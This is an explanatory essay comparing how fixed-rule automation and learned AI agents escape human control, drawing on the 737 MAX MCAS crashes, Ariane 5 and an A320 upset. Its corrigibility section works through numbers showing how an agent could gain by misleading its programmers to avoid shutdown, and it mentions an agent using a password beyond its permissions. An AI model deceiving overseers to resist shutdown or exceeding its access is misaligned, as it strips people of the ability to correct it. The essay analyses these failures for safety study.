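# Do fixed-rule automation and general AI systems fail to stay under control in different ways?

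## The question and the terms it needs

Fixed-rule automation, such as the flight-control laws of an airliner, is software that responds to each input according to instructions people wrote. A learned model gets its behaviour from numerical weights, which a training process sets using data or a reward signal. A general-purpose agent is a learned model that can use tools, such as a web browser and a command line, and attempt many kinds of task, including kinds that never came up in its training. Both fixed-rule automation and general-purpose agents can have control failures, events in which the people in charge cannot make a system do, or stop doing, what they intend. Researchers disagree about whether the two fail in different ways, and much engineering practice and law depends on who is right.

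One camp holds that AI is just another kind of software. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list techniques from older engineering fields and argue that they carry over to AI. These include fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state; circuit breakers, which halt a system when a measurement crosses a threshold; and the security principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. Yann LeCun, who compares AI with jet engines in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, belongs to the same camp. So does Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who called rejecting other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes smart people have made. He wanted AI researchers to write hundreds of pages of specification, application by application.

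The other camp holds that systems which generalise from their training fail in a way that the older methods do not address. The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that because these systems learn how to reach a goal without being told how, nobody can reliably predict what they will do to reach it. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, answers Achiam directly in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021, alongside people who built missile guidance systems and an instrument that had to survive in the sun's corona. He says their method starts with knowing which situations matter and exactly what the device must do in each. It also needs a model of the device that can predict its performance from the tolerances of its components, and tests that produce many measurements to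 compare with the predictions. The method suits a sensor, which must output quantity X every Y milliseconds with noise below Z. Byrnes contrasts this with an AI that founds and runs a company, which would be worth so much money precisely because nobody can write down what it should be doing at any given moment.

Byrnes and his opponents are partly arguing about different machines, because he is talking about systems far more capable than the ones they mostly have in mind. A commenter under his essay, for example, points out that AI companies already write long specifications for how present models should behave, and that these documents keep growing. The two sides also use "AI", "failure" and "control" in several senses each.

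### Where the behaviour comes from

A wing loses lift if it meets the air too steeply. Either fixed-rule automation or a general AI system could do the job of pushing the nose down before that happens. Pilots call the angle between the wing and the oncoming air the angle of attack, and a vane on the fuselage measures it.

The written version is a single rule: if the measured angle exceeds a limit, trim the nose down. (Boeing's MCAS on the 737 MAX was a rule of this kind. People still dispute whether it counts as AI; the machine-generated label in the OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) classifies it as AI because it acts on sensor data.) People chose the limit, say 14 degrees, wrote the requirement that the code implements, and checked the code against that requirement. If the nose drops at the wrong moment, an investigator has only a few things to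 check, each of which a person can understand: the vane, the wiring, the 14-degree limit, the code, and the requirement.

To build the learned version, engineers would collect recordings of many thousands of flights, with the angle, the speed, the flap setting and what skilled pilots did with the trim. They would start a neural network with arbitrary weights, compare its output with the pilot's action at each recorded moment, and adjust the weights slightly to shrink the difference. After millions of adjustments, the network would trim much as the pilots did. No single weight would be the 14-degree limit. If the network acted as though there were a limit, that limit would be spread over thousands of weights, and it might change with speed or flap setting in ways no one chose. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, draw the same contrast between hand-written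 instructions and patterns a model learns from data.

An investigator of the learned version would still check the vane and the wiring, but the remaining checks would be different. They would cover which flights the recordings left out, how the engineers scored the network, whether the moment of failure resembled anything in the recordings, and finally the weights, which people mostly cannot interpret. The usual repair is more training, which can also change other behaviour.

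People wrote the rule's mapping from angles to trim commands. They also wrote the program that runs this network, but not the network's mapping. Both systems are deterministic, since once the network's weights stop changing, it gives the same output for the same input every time, just as the rule does.

This matters for assurance, the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough to use. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, explains why testing cannot supply it alone (Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*). American guidance for airliners asks for no catastrophic failure in the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. That life comes to about a billion flight hours, and testers can manage about a hundred thousand. A hundred thousand hours without failure gives roughly even odds of getting through another hundred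 thousand, and a negligible chance of a billion. The confidence has to start somewhere else, with scrutiny that justifies believing the software has no faults at all. Write p for the probability that it is fault-free, and q for the probability that it fails in a given hour if it is faulty. Then the chance of surviving n hours is

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero while the first stays constant. Rushby uses values of p above 0.9. But reviewers can justify such a value only by examining requirements and a visible design, and a trained network has training data instead.

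### Three properties that the debate runs together

A general-purpose agent differs from a flight-control law in three ways. It has learned its behaviour, it can handle many kinds of task instead of a narrow one, and it works towards a result through steps that nobody specified. Aguirre distinguishes a similar set of properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) and attributes the danger to their combination.

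| System | Written or learned | Narrow or general | Acting once or over many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot holding an altitude | Written | Narrow | Many steps, each a fixed response to the current error |
| Image classifier | Learned | Narrow | Once per image |
| General-purpose agent | Learned | General | Many steps, in an order it works out as it goes |

The autopilot's place in the last column may look odd, because it does pursue a result. It repeatedly measures the gap between the actual altitude and the one the pilot set, and moves the controls to close it. But it cannot look for another route. An agent starts from a goal that a user typed in ordinary language, and takes intermediate steps that nobody specified. Bengio and colleagues describe how memory, a browser and a computer interface let it plan and act with much less human help.

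Rushby gives a practical example of narrowness in current cockpit automation, which does local tasks and leaves the pilot to coordinate them. When things get difficult, it shuts off without warning and leaves the pilot to handle the problem. A system that replaced a copilot would have to handle the radio, read the weather, share out tasks in an emergency, and keep working when things got difficult. Pilots dislike automation that shuts off, but shutting off limits the damage it can do because it is no longer acting.

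Other combinations exist. A chess program of the 1980s was written, narrow and active over many moves, while a chatbot that answers one question is learned, general and stops after its answer. Nobody has had much success building a system that is both written and general. When a general system fails, it is therefore also a learned one, and the failure alone does not show which property caused it. Comparisons that keep the task the same and change only the method are more useful than individual cases for answering this question.

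### Four sources of failure

A specification is the statement of what a system should do. It can be a requirements document, code, a reward or an instruction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates defining a system's purpose from verifying that it works as specified. A system can pass verification even if its purpose was badly defined.

The nose-down computer can fail in four ways. The simplest is a broken part. If the vane sticks at 20 degrees, for example, either version pushes the nose down in level flight.

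The specification can also be wrong. Suppose the engineers set a limit that suits cruising flight and forget that the safe angle changes when the flaps are out. The code implements the requirement correctly, so checking it against the requirement finds no error. The learned version can have a similar problem, which Bengio and colleagues call goal misspecification, where the objective is an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wanted. For example, a network scored on how well it copies pilots will also copy their bad habits.

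A system may also be used in conditions it wasn't designed for. Its operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions they built or trained it for and those in which it is used. For example, ice on a wing lowers the angle at which the wing stalls. If neither the requirement nor the recordings took account of ice, the rule will respond as it always does, which will be too late. An engineer could predict this from the code, but would have to test the network to find out what it will do.

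The last source is a learned goal that differs from the intended one. Suppose nearly all the recordings come from steady level flight, where the angle of attack equals the nose's angle above the horizon. A network that learned to control either angle would earn the same score. In a steep descent the two angles differ, and a network that had learned to control the nose's angle would competently hold it steady while the wing stalled. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

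Goal misgeneralisation and ordinary failure under distribution shift both appear when conditions change, so a sceptic can fairly object that the first is only a new name for the second. They differ in whether the system keeps its skill. A network that meets conditions it cannot handle may trim erratically, which is at least easy to notice, whereas one with a misgeneralised goal skilfully pursues the wrong thing. The word "goal" adds little for a device that only trims a tailplane. It would add more for a system that can plan, because such a system could use its skill to get past obstacles, though whether that happens is a matter for evidence. Broken parts, bad specifications and unforeseen conditions affect both fixed-rule and general AI systems, often several at once, but only a system that learns can misgeneralise a learned goal.

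### Reliability and containment

Reliability means that a system does its job under the conditions its makers designed it for, and containment means that the effects of its actions stay within limits its operators have set. A system can have one without the other. An autopilot that disconnects at the first gust of wind is unreliable, but it is still contained. Containment fails when an agent finishes its assignment with a password it was never meant to use, even if the agent is reliable.

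Byrnes also separates reliability from robustness. A car might be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but only 10% or 0% reliable in cold rain. He is willing to believe that language models can reach a figure like 99.99% on a specific task, but he does not think anyone knows how to make them robust without a much deeper understanding of how they work.

Once these terms are separated, the two camps turn out to be partly addressing different questions. Least privilege and circuit breakers contain a system, and they work even if no one understands why it does what it does. Byrnes asks how anyone could know that a system will act well in a situation nobody has tested. He considers the objection that engineers need only specify what a system must *not* do. He answers that a capable system will find the loopholes in any list of prohibitions, and that if it could reliably follow the spirit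 of the list, one item would be enough. This answer is strong where the system itself has to obey the prohibition, but weaker where a separate mechanism enforces the limit. A program on a computer with no network connection cannot reach the internet, whatever it learned in training, so the remaining question is whether the barrier holds.

Rushby proposes a barrier that combines the two technologies. An operational system, possibly a learned one, does the work, while a simpler monitor checks its behaviour against explicit safety rules and switches to a safe alternative when that behaviour breaks them. This works only for limits that someone can state. Rushby argues that checking the work is much easier than doing it, and that people can inspect the monitor's requirements. He also warns that false alarms are themselves dangerous and that the idea needs practical trials.

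Corrigibility is a system's disposition to tolerate or assist attempts to correct it or switch it off. The term hardly applies to a fixed-rule system, whose off switch works only if the designers wired it correctly. An agent that plans, however, can take into account how a shutdown would affect its task.

### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

A causal model represents what depends on what and how things would change if something were altered from outside. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Judea Pearl ranks causal questions on three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining otherwise).

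In an invented example, an airline logs 1,000 flights by aircraft with a wing heater. Crews switch the heater on mostly when they meet ice, and their choice depends only on the weather. "Trouble" means a loss of lift.

| Weather | Heater | Flights | Flights with trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | On | 180 | 18 |
| Ice | Off | 20 | 8 |
| Clear | On | 20 | 0 |
| Clear | Off | 780 | 0 |

In the first case, seeing, 18 of the 200 flights with the heater on had trouble (9%), compared with 8 of the 800 with it off (1%). These are the right figures for deciding which past flights to inspect, and it makes sense to start with those with the heater on.

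An intervention sets a variable from outside rather than observing its value. If the airline orders every crew to switch the heater on, a fifth of all flights meet ice and a tenth of those have trouble, so the trouble rate is 0.2 × 10% = 2%. If the airline bans the heater, the rate is 0.2 × 40% = 8%. The heater therefore reduces trouble, even though the log shows more trouble on flights that used it. In Pearl's notation, P(trouble | on) is 9% while P(trouble | do(on)) is 2%. The two differ because the heated flights in the log met ice nine times in ten, while only a fifth of all flights do.

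The last level concerns a single flight, such as whether the heater would have saved one that flew with it off and had trouble. That flight must have met ice. Out of every 100 flights that meet ice, 40 have trouble without heat and 10 have trouble with it. If those 10 are all among the 40, heat would have saved 30 of the 40, so the probability that it would have saved this flight is 75%. If the 10 are other flights, which the heater itself upset, heat would have saved all 40, including this one. Even a randomised trial could not show which case is true, because nobody can fly the same flight both with and without heat. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) states more generally that answers at a higher level also settle questions at lower levels, but higher-level questions do not in general reduce to lower-level ones.

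*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised learning, which fits a model to labelled examples, on the level of seeing. A model trained on the airline's log without the weather column will predict trouble accurately, but if it uses those predictions to choose the heater setting, it will leave the heater off. The rate of trouble is then 8%, when 2% was achievable. This six-point gap is the model's regret, which is how far an agent's result falls short of the best achievable one.

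The written rule "heater on in ice" avoids the mistake without representing any of this. The causal model was in the engineers' heads, and if the facts change, the rule stays wrong until an engineer revises it. A learned system with its own causal model could adjust. It could also work out the effects of changes nobody had shown it, possibly including changes to the controls its operators rely on. The same ability might therefore make it more reliable in new conditions and harder to contain. Researchers have tried to settle with theorems whether an agent that copes well with change must have such a model.

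## The Boeing 737 MAX: a fixed rule that overrode its pilots

The nose-down computer in the earlier example is a simplified version of Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which played a central part in two crashes of the 737 MAX. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both crews fought to stop MCAS from pushing the nose down, and both failed. Programmers wrote all of MCAS, and it did one narrow job and learned nothing, so a control failure doesn't require a system that learns or plans.

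### How MCAS worked

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the 737. Because the engines did not fit under the 737's low wing, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

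Certification requires a test in a tight, high-speed turn at a high angle of attack, where the force the pilot feels on the control column must change smoothly. On the MAX, the column went slacker as the pilot pulled. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found that they did not solve the problem, and chose a software fix.

The software acted on the plane's tail. A 737's horizontal stabiliser is a small wing that pivots as a whole, and the elevator is a hinged flap along its rear edge. Pilots move the elevator with the control column. They adjust ("trim") the stabiliser with an electric motor so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. Because the stabiliser is larger, it can overpower the elevator if it is far enough out of position, however hard the pilot pulls.

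MCAS ran only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two vanes. If the angle exceeded a threshold, MCAS turned the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the thumb switch that trims the stabiliser, but this also reset MCAS. If the angle still read too high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS began again.

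This makes sense when the reading is correct, because lowering the nose brings the angle below the threshold and MCAS stops. But if the vane reads too high whatever the aircraft does, lowering the nose may never bring the reading below the threshold, so the cycle can continue indefinitely. Pilots naturally respond to an unwanted nose-down movement by trimming back, which allowed MCAS to push the nose down again. If they had not touched the trim switch, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser once and then paused.

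As originally designed, MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. It activated only when both the G-force and the angle of attack were high, so one faulty vane could not have triggered it in gentle flight. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. Because G-forces are small at those speeds, Boeing dropped the G-force condition, and because the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Hours after senior managers approved the change, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign.

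### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack vane on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement was miscalibrated by about 21 degrees, and nobody noticed.

On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker (a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall) went off at take-off. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the crew judged the captain's instruments unreliable, and the copilot took over the flying. After three automatic nose-down movements, the crew set the stabiliser trim switches to "cut out", which disconnects the motor. This worked, and they flew on to Jakarta. FlightGlobal reports that the captain then recorded three other problems in the maintenance log but didn't mention the stabiliser or the switches, and that the crew returned the switches to their normal position. The engineers in Jakarta therefore worked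 on the airspeed and altitude instruments, and the next crew never learned that the cut-out had been needed.

That crew took off the following morning as Lion Air 610. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, published an almost second-by-second record of the flight in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). The stick shaker was active again, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. When the flaps reached the retracted position, automatic trim ran for ten seconds and took the stabiliser from 6.1 units to 3.8. (A unit is one degree, and a lower number means more nose-down.)

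The captain then called for the flaps to be extended again. This disabled MCAS, although the pilots had no way of knowing that, and for nearly three minutes the only automatic trim came from an older function that makes small adjustments for speed. The flaps then went back in, with no discussion of it on the voice recorder, and MCAS started again as soon as they were fully retracted.

MCAS activated 21 times over roughly the next five minutes. The captain trimmed back after each activation and kept the stabiliser between about 4.5 and 6.3 units. The durations in KNKT's record add up to roughly a minute and a half of nose-down trim by MCAS and about two minutes of nose-up trim by the crew. During this time, the first officer was looking for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. He told the captain there wasn't one, then found it on page 10.1 and was reading from it while air traffic controllers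 kept giving the crew new headings.

The captain then asked the first officer to take the controls. *What The Lion Air Report Tells Us About MAX, Crew And Maintenance* (2019) notes that he failed to mention the trouble he was having or the repeated trimming it required. The first officer also trimmed back, but in bursts too short to keep up.

| Time (UTC) | MCAS nose-down trim | Stabiliser afterwards | First officer's nose-up trim | First officer's pull on the column |
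|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 3.4 units | 1 s | not recorded here |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 2.9 units | 5 s | 65 lb |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 1.3 units | 2 s | 82 lb |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 0.3 units | 2 s | 93 lb |

By the last row he was pulling with more than 40 kilograms of force, and the aircraft was descending at over 10,000 feet a minute. MCAS was active when the recording ended at 23:31:54. All 189 people on board died.

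### Ethiopian 302

After the first crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and how to counteract it. Regulators required airlines to pass the instructions on to pilots but, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, did not require formal training. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, and the left stick shaker went off immediately. The *Final Report B38M (ET-AVJ) southeast of Addis Ababa Ethiopia 10 Mar 2019* (2022) by Ethiopia's accident investigators, the EAIB, describes four nose-down movements that the crew did not initiate. The crew could not recover from the last one, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

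Unlike the crew of Lion Air 610, these pilots did use the cut-out switches, which stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser. But the switches also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so they could undo what MCAS had already done only by turning a wheel by hand. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure on the tail made the wheel extremely hard to turn. The pilots switched the motor back on and trimmed briefly, and within seconds MCAS activated for the last time. The pilots needed a way to reverse what MCAS had done, as well as a switch to stop it from doing more.

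Investigators still disagree about what damaged the vane and how much of this the crew could have prevented. The American investigator, the NTSB, concluded that an impact, most likely with a bird, broke off the vane, while the Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault. The NTSB also concluded that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The NTSB (2022) published its comments itself after finding them missing from the Ethiopian report. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because the NTSB investigates for the country that built the aircraft and the Ethiopian investigators work for the country whose government owns the airline. Both accept, however, that MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false reading.

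### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing considered unwanted MCAS activation in its safety analysis. It assumed that pilots would quickly recognise it as a runaway stabiliser, an emergency with its own checklist, and use the cut-out switches. In effect, Boeing relied on the pilots as the safeguard instead of having MCAS check the second sensor.

Boeing had evidence that this backup might be too slow. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing's internal documents gave four seconds as a typical reaction time and repeated the ten-second result in successive revisions, but that Boeing never told the FAA about that result. The test also did not resemble what the Lion Air pilots faced. They had a shaking control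 column, conflicting instruments and constant radio calls, and the nose-down movements stopped whenever they trimmed, whereas pilots usually expect a runaway stabiliser to keep running.

Boeing engineers had asked the right questions. One asked in 2015 whether a single failed sensor could mislead MCAS. Another asked in June 2016 what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. That same month, an engineer wrote that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but he did not think this was a safety issue. The chief project engineer approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack vane or that it could activate repeatedly.

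Boeing already had much of the remedy in the version of MCAS it had earlier built for the Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. The changes Boeing described after the Lion Air investigation brought the MAX's version much closer to the tanker's.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX at certification | 737 MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One | Two, which must agree |
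| Activations | Once | Repeated after pilot trim | Once per high reading |
| Limit on its power | Low | 2.5 degrees each time | Always low enough for the column to override |

Tanker pilots could also deactivate MCAS just by pulling back on the column. Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019. American airlines could fly it again from November 2020, after the software changes and with new simulator training for pilots.

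A person can read and check all the software changes, which are a comparison between two numbers, a count and a cap. Once investigators knew what had happened, engineers could identify exactly which lines of code were wrong and show that the new ones prevented the same sequence of events. This is an advantage of fixed rules, but here it helped only after 346 people had died. The original code was just as readable before the crashes, and the people who approved it misunderstood what it did.

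### Did MCAS resist correction?

In 2019 a writer on AI safety argued that MCAS was a real-world failure of corrigibility. He said that cruise control disengages as soon as the driver touches the brake, whereas MCAS kept reactivating, disregarding critical human input and overriding the pilots to carry out its function. He admitted that calling MCAS a specialised AI was a stretch, and that it probably would not have blocked a software update. But he thought a small step would complete the failure, such as giving a life-critical system a built-in check that rejects updates to its own code.

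*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard definition of a corrigible system. Such a system must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least tell its programmers about the breakage. It must also preserve their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

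MCAS meets the first requirement because the cut-out switches disconnected the motor, so they worked whatever MCAS computed. It could not deceive anyone, modify itself or build anything. It clearly falls short only on the third requirement, because it gave no warning that the two vanes disagreed. The MAX was supposed to have a separate alert for that, but it did not work on most of the aircraft.

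MCAS meets the definition so easily because the definition was written for a different problem. Soares and colleagues observe that it is straightforward to make a simple system shut down at the press of a button, but harder when the system has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the button or talking people out of pressing it. They show how a motive to resist shutdown can arise when a system simply maximises its objective, even if nobody programmed that motive in.

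Some invented numbers make their argument concrete. Suppose an agent gets a value of 10 from its task if nobody presses the button, and S if somebody presses it and the agent shuts down. If it behaves normally, its programmers press the button half the time. By misleading them, at a cost of 1, it can cut this to one time in ten. The expected values are

normal behaviour: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × S

misleading the programmers: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × S

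If S is below 7.75, the agent does better by misleading them. Now suppose it could also give up 1 unit of value to raise the chance of a press to nine in ten. If S is above 10.25, the agent does better by getting itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming. It leaves the button alone only when S is between those two figures. Soares and colleagues prove that thresholds of both kinds exist. They suggest setting the value of shutdown equal to the most the agent could get without one (10 in this example), but they had no proposal that met all their requirements.

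Nothing in MCAS corresponds to these quantities. It had no estimate of how likely anyone was to switch it off, no value for carrying on, and no representation of the pilots as people with intentions. Their trim switch determined only when it stopped and when it started the five-second count. Representing the pilots might even have helped, since a copilot who saw the captain repeatedly undoing the same action would start to suspect that the action was wrong.

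The 2019 argument is still right about what the crew experienced. The captain of Lion Air 610 repeatedly corrected the system, but each correction lasted only a few seconds, and whether the system had a motive made no difference to him. Being able to switch a system off also helps little if people don't know it exists. In 2013, Boeing employees had agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the older speed-trim function, because presenting it as new might mean more certification work and training. Boeing left pilots without information they needed to correct the software, which did not itself deceive anyone.

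Training pilots and comparing readings from two vanes fixed MCAS because MCAS could not respond by looking for another way to move the tail. These remedies would not be enough for a system that could look for ways around them. Soares and colleagues had this problem in mind, and the agents that went outside their limits in 2026 are better cases for studying it.

### Was it an aligned system that killed people?

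A later argument about MCAS makes nearly the opposite point. Many safety researchers call a system aligned if it is trying to do what its designers want. On this view, MCAS was aligned because it was trying to prevent stalls, as its designers wanted, and it responded sensibly to the false readings it got from the vane. The conclusion is that an aligned system has already killed hundreds of people, so making AI aligned will not be enough to make it safe.

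The conclusion is reasonable, since a well-meaning agent with bad information can do terrible harm, and the MAX is a reminder of that. The description of MCAS is less convincing, because a rule that compares an angle with a threshold isn't trying to do anything. If "trying" only means carrying out its code, then every program that runs is aligned.

MCAS's code matched its detailed design, but that design contradicted Boeing's own requirements, which stated that MCAS must have no "objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" and must not interfere with recovery from a dive. Some of the people responsible for MCAS believed that it behaved differently than it did. This fits the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's long-held view that software accidents mostly come from flawed requirements, not coding errors. The designers should also have planned for a false reading, since aircraft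 sensors break and birds hit them. A second vane was already fitted on the other side of the nose, and MCAS could have compared the two readings.

One defender of the argument points out that engineers could have implemented MCAS with a neural network. A faulty vane would have misled the network just as it misled the rule, and with the same 2.5 degrees of authority and the same reset, the network could have crashed both aircraft. The fatal choices concerned what the system could sense, how far it could move the stabilizer, and how pilots could stop it, and engineers have to make the same kinds of choices for learned systems.

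### When a machine should take control

Two other aircraft systems show that automation should not always give way to the pilot.

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, or lose track of where the ground is. Since 2014, American F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which Lockheed Martin developed with NASA and the Air Force. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it pulled up, and compares this with a stored map of the terrain. When that path is about to touch the ground, the system takes the controls, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard, and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn and his aircraft went into a steep dive. The system pulled the aircraft out without waiting for his permission, which saved his life.

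Like MCAS, this is a fixed rule that overrides the pilot, but it acts only at almost the last moment, when a pilot who could see the danger would normally have pulled up already. It therefore rarely conflicts with what the pilot is trying to do. Pilots know about the system, can override it with a switch on the stick, and regain control of the aircraft within seconds.

Aeroflot flight 593 had the opposite problem, because its autopilot yielded to the person at the controls. In March 1994, on an Airbus A310 flying over Siberia, the captain let his teenage son sit at the controls while the autopilot was on. The boy held the wheel against the autopilot for about half a minute. The autopilot was designed to yield to sustained force, so it released the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft, and continued to control the rest. A light came on but no alarm sounded, and the pilots, who had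 trained on Soviet aircraft that gave an audible warning, did not notice.

The aircraft rolled into a turn too steep for it to maintain altitude. The autopilot, still set to hold that altitude, raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The crew nearly regained control, but the aircraft hit the ground, killing all 75 people on board.

This autopilot met the cruise-control standard better than MCAS did, because it yielded when someone turned the control wheel. But that person was a child, the autopilot gave up only one of its controls, and the pilots believed it still had all of them. The Lion Air crew had the reverse problem, since they were flying by hand and did not know that software was also moving the tail.

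## Ariane 5 and the Airbus A320: fixed software outside its designers' assumptions

MCAS caused harm when a sensor gave it a false reading. Software can also fail while every sensor works, if its designers assumed something about the world that has stopped being true. This happened on the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at 3,700 metres, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, set up the independent Ariane 5 Inquiry Board. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the loss to a number too large for the memory the program had set aside for it.

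### The number that did not fit

Ariane 5's inertial reference system used gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer to work out which way the rocket was pointing and how fast it was moving. It sent the results to the main computer, which steered the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. The system and its software were nearly the same as on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

One part of the software was useful only on the launch pad. It aligned the unit by finding the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation, which assumes that the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly if they halted it in the last few seconds. Otherwise they would have had to repeat the alignment, which normally took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different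 countdown and didn't need it, but the engineers left it in, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

While it ran, the function calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. Anything larger caused an error. The engineers had checked every operation that might cause such an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

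On Ariane 4, the horizontal bias value stayed safely below the limit. But Ariane 5 accelerated harder and followed a different path, and the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. To use invented numbers, if horizontal bias peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4 and grew in proportion to velocity, it would reach 50,000 on Ariane 5, which is too large for a signed 16-bit integer.

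The engineers built the software for Ariane 4's trajectories and used it on Ariane 5's, which was a distribution shift even though the program had not learned from data. A neural network trained on Ariane 4 flights could have failed for the same reason. But with the written program, anyone with the code and the planned trajectory could have calculated before launch that the variable would overflow.

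Nobody did the calculation, because the project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The unit's specification also did not state the operating limits that followed from its design. The Board thought such a statement, in effect an operational design domain, should be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

### Why the backup failed too

The rocket carried two inertial units, one active and one running in parallel as a backup. This protects well against random breakages. If each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking during a flight, and the breakages are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million. But the two units had identical software and sensed the same motion, so a number that overflowed in one would also overflow in the other. The backup stopped 36.7 seconds after the main engine received its ignition command, and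 the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later.

The overflow did not have to destroy the rocket, since the value had no use in flight. However, the specification required the unit, after any software error, to report the failure, save a record of its state and shut down its processor. This makes sense when a chip has broken and a working spare is ready, but here it shut down two units with working hardware. The Board noted that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it".

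When the active unit shut down, it sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer over the connection that normally carried flight data. The main computer processed the pattern as flight data and wrongly calculated that the rocket had swung off course. To correct this, it moved the nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned to an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow, and the force of the air tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system. That system did not depend on the guidance software, and it worked as designed.

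Searchers found both inertial units in the wreckage, and investigators read the data stored in their memory. The data matched the code, and simulations using the actual trajectory reproduced the failure. The Board therefore considered the sequence of events established beyond reasonable doubt.

A ground test would have exposed the problem before launch. Engineers could have mounted an inertial unit on a turntable and fed it simulated accelerations from an Ariane 5 flight. They did run many simulations of complete flights, but with software substitutes for the inertial units. The project had originally planned to include the real units but dropped that plan in 1992.

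### The A320 that pitched down

The cause of the Airbus incident is much less certain. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, BEA. The American investigators' preliminary findings, reproduced by the independent archive NTSB Reports (2025), put the loss of altitude at about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants still suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

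An A320 pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the plane's control surfaces. Two of these computers, the elevator-aileron computers (ELACs), control pitch and roll. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* (2025) reports that JetBlue told the FAA that the second ELAC had caused the movement and that the airline had replaced the unit. The French notice adds that the nose probably dropped while control was switching from one ELAC to the other.

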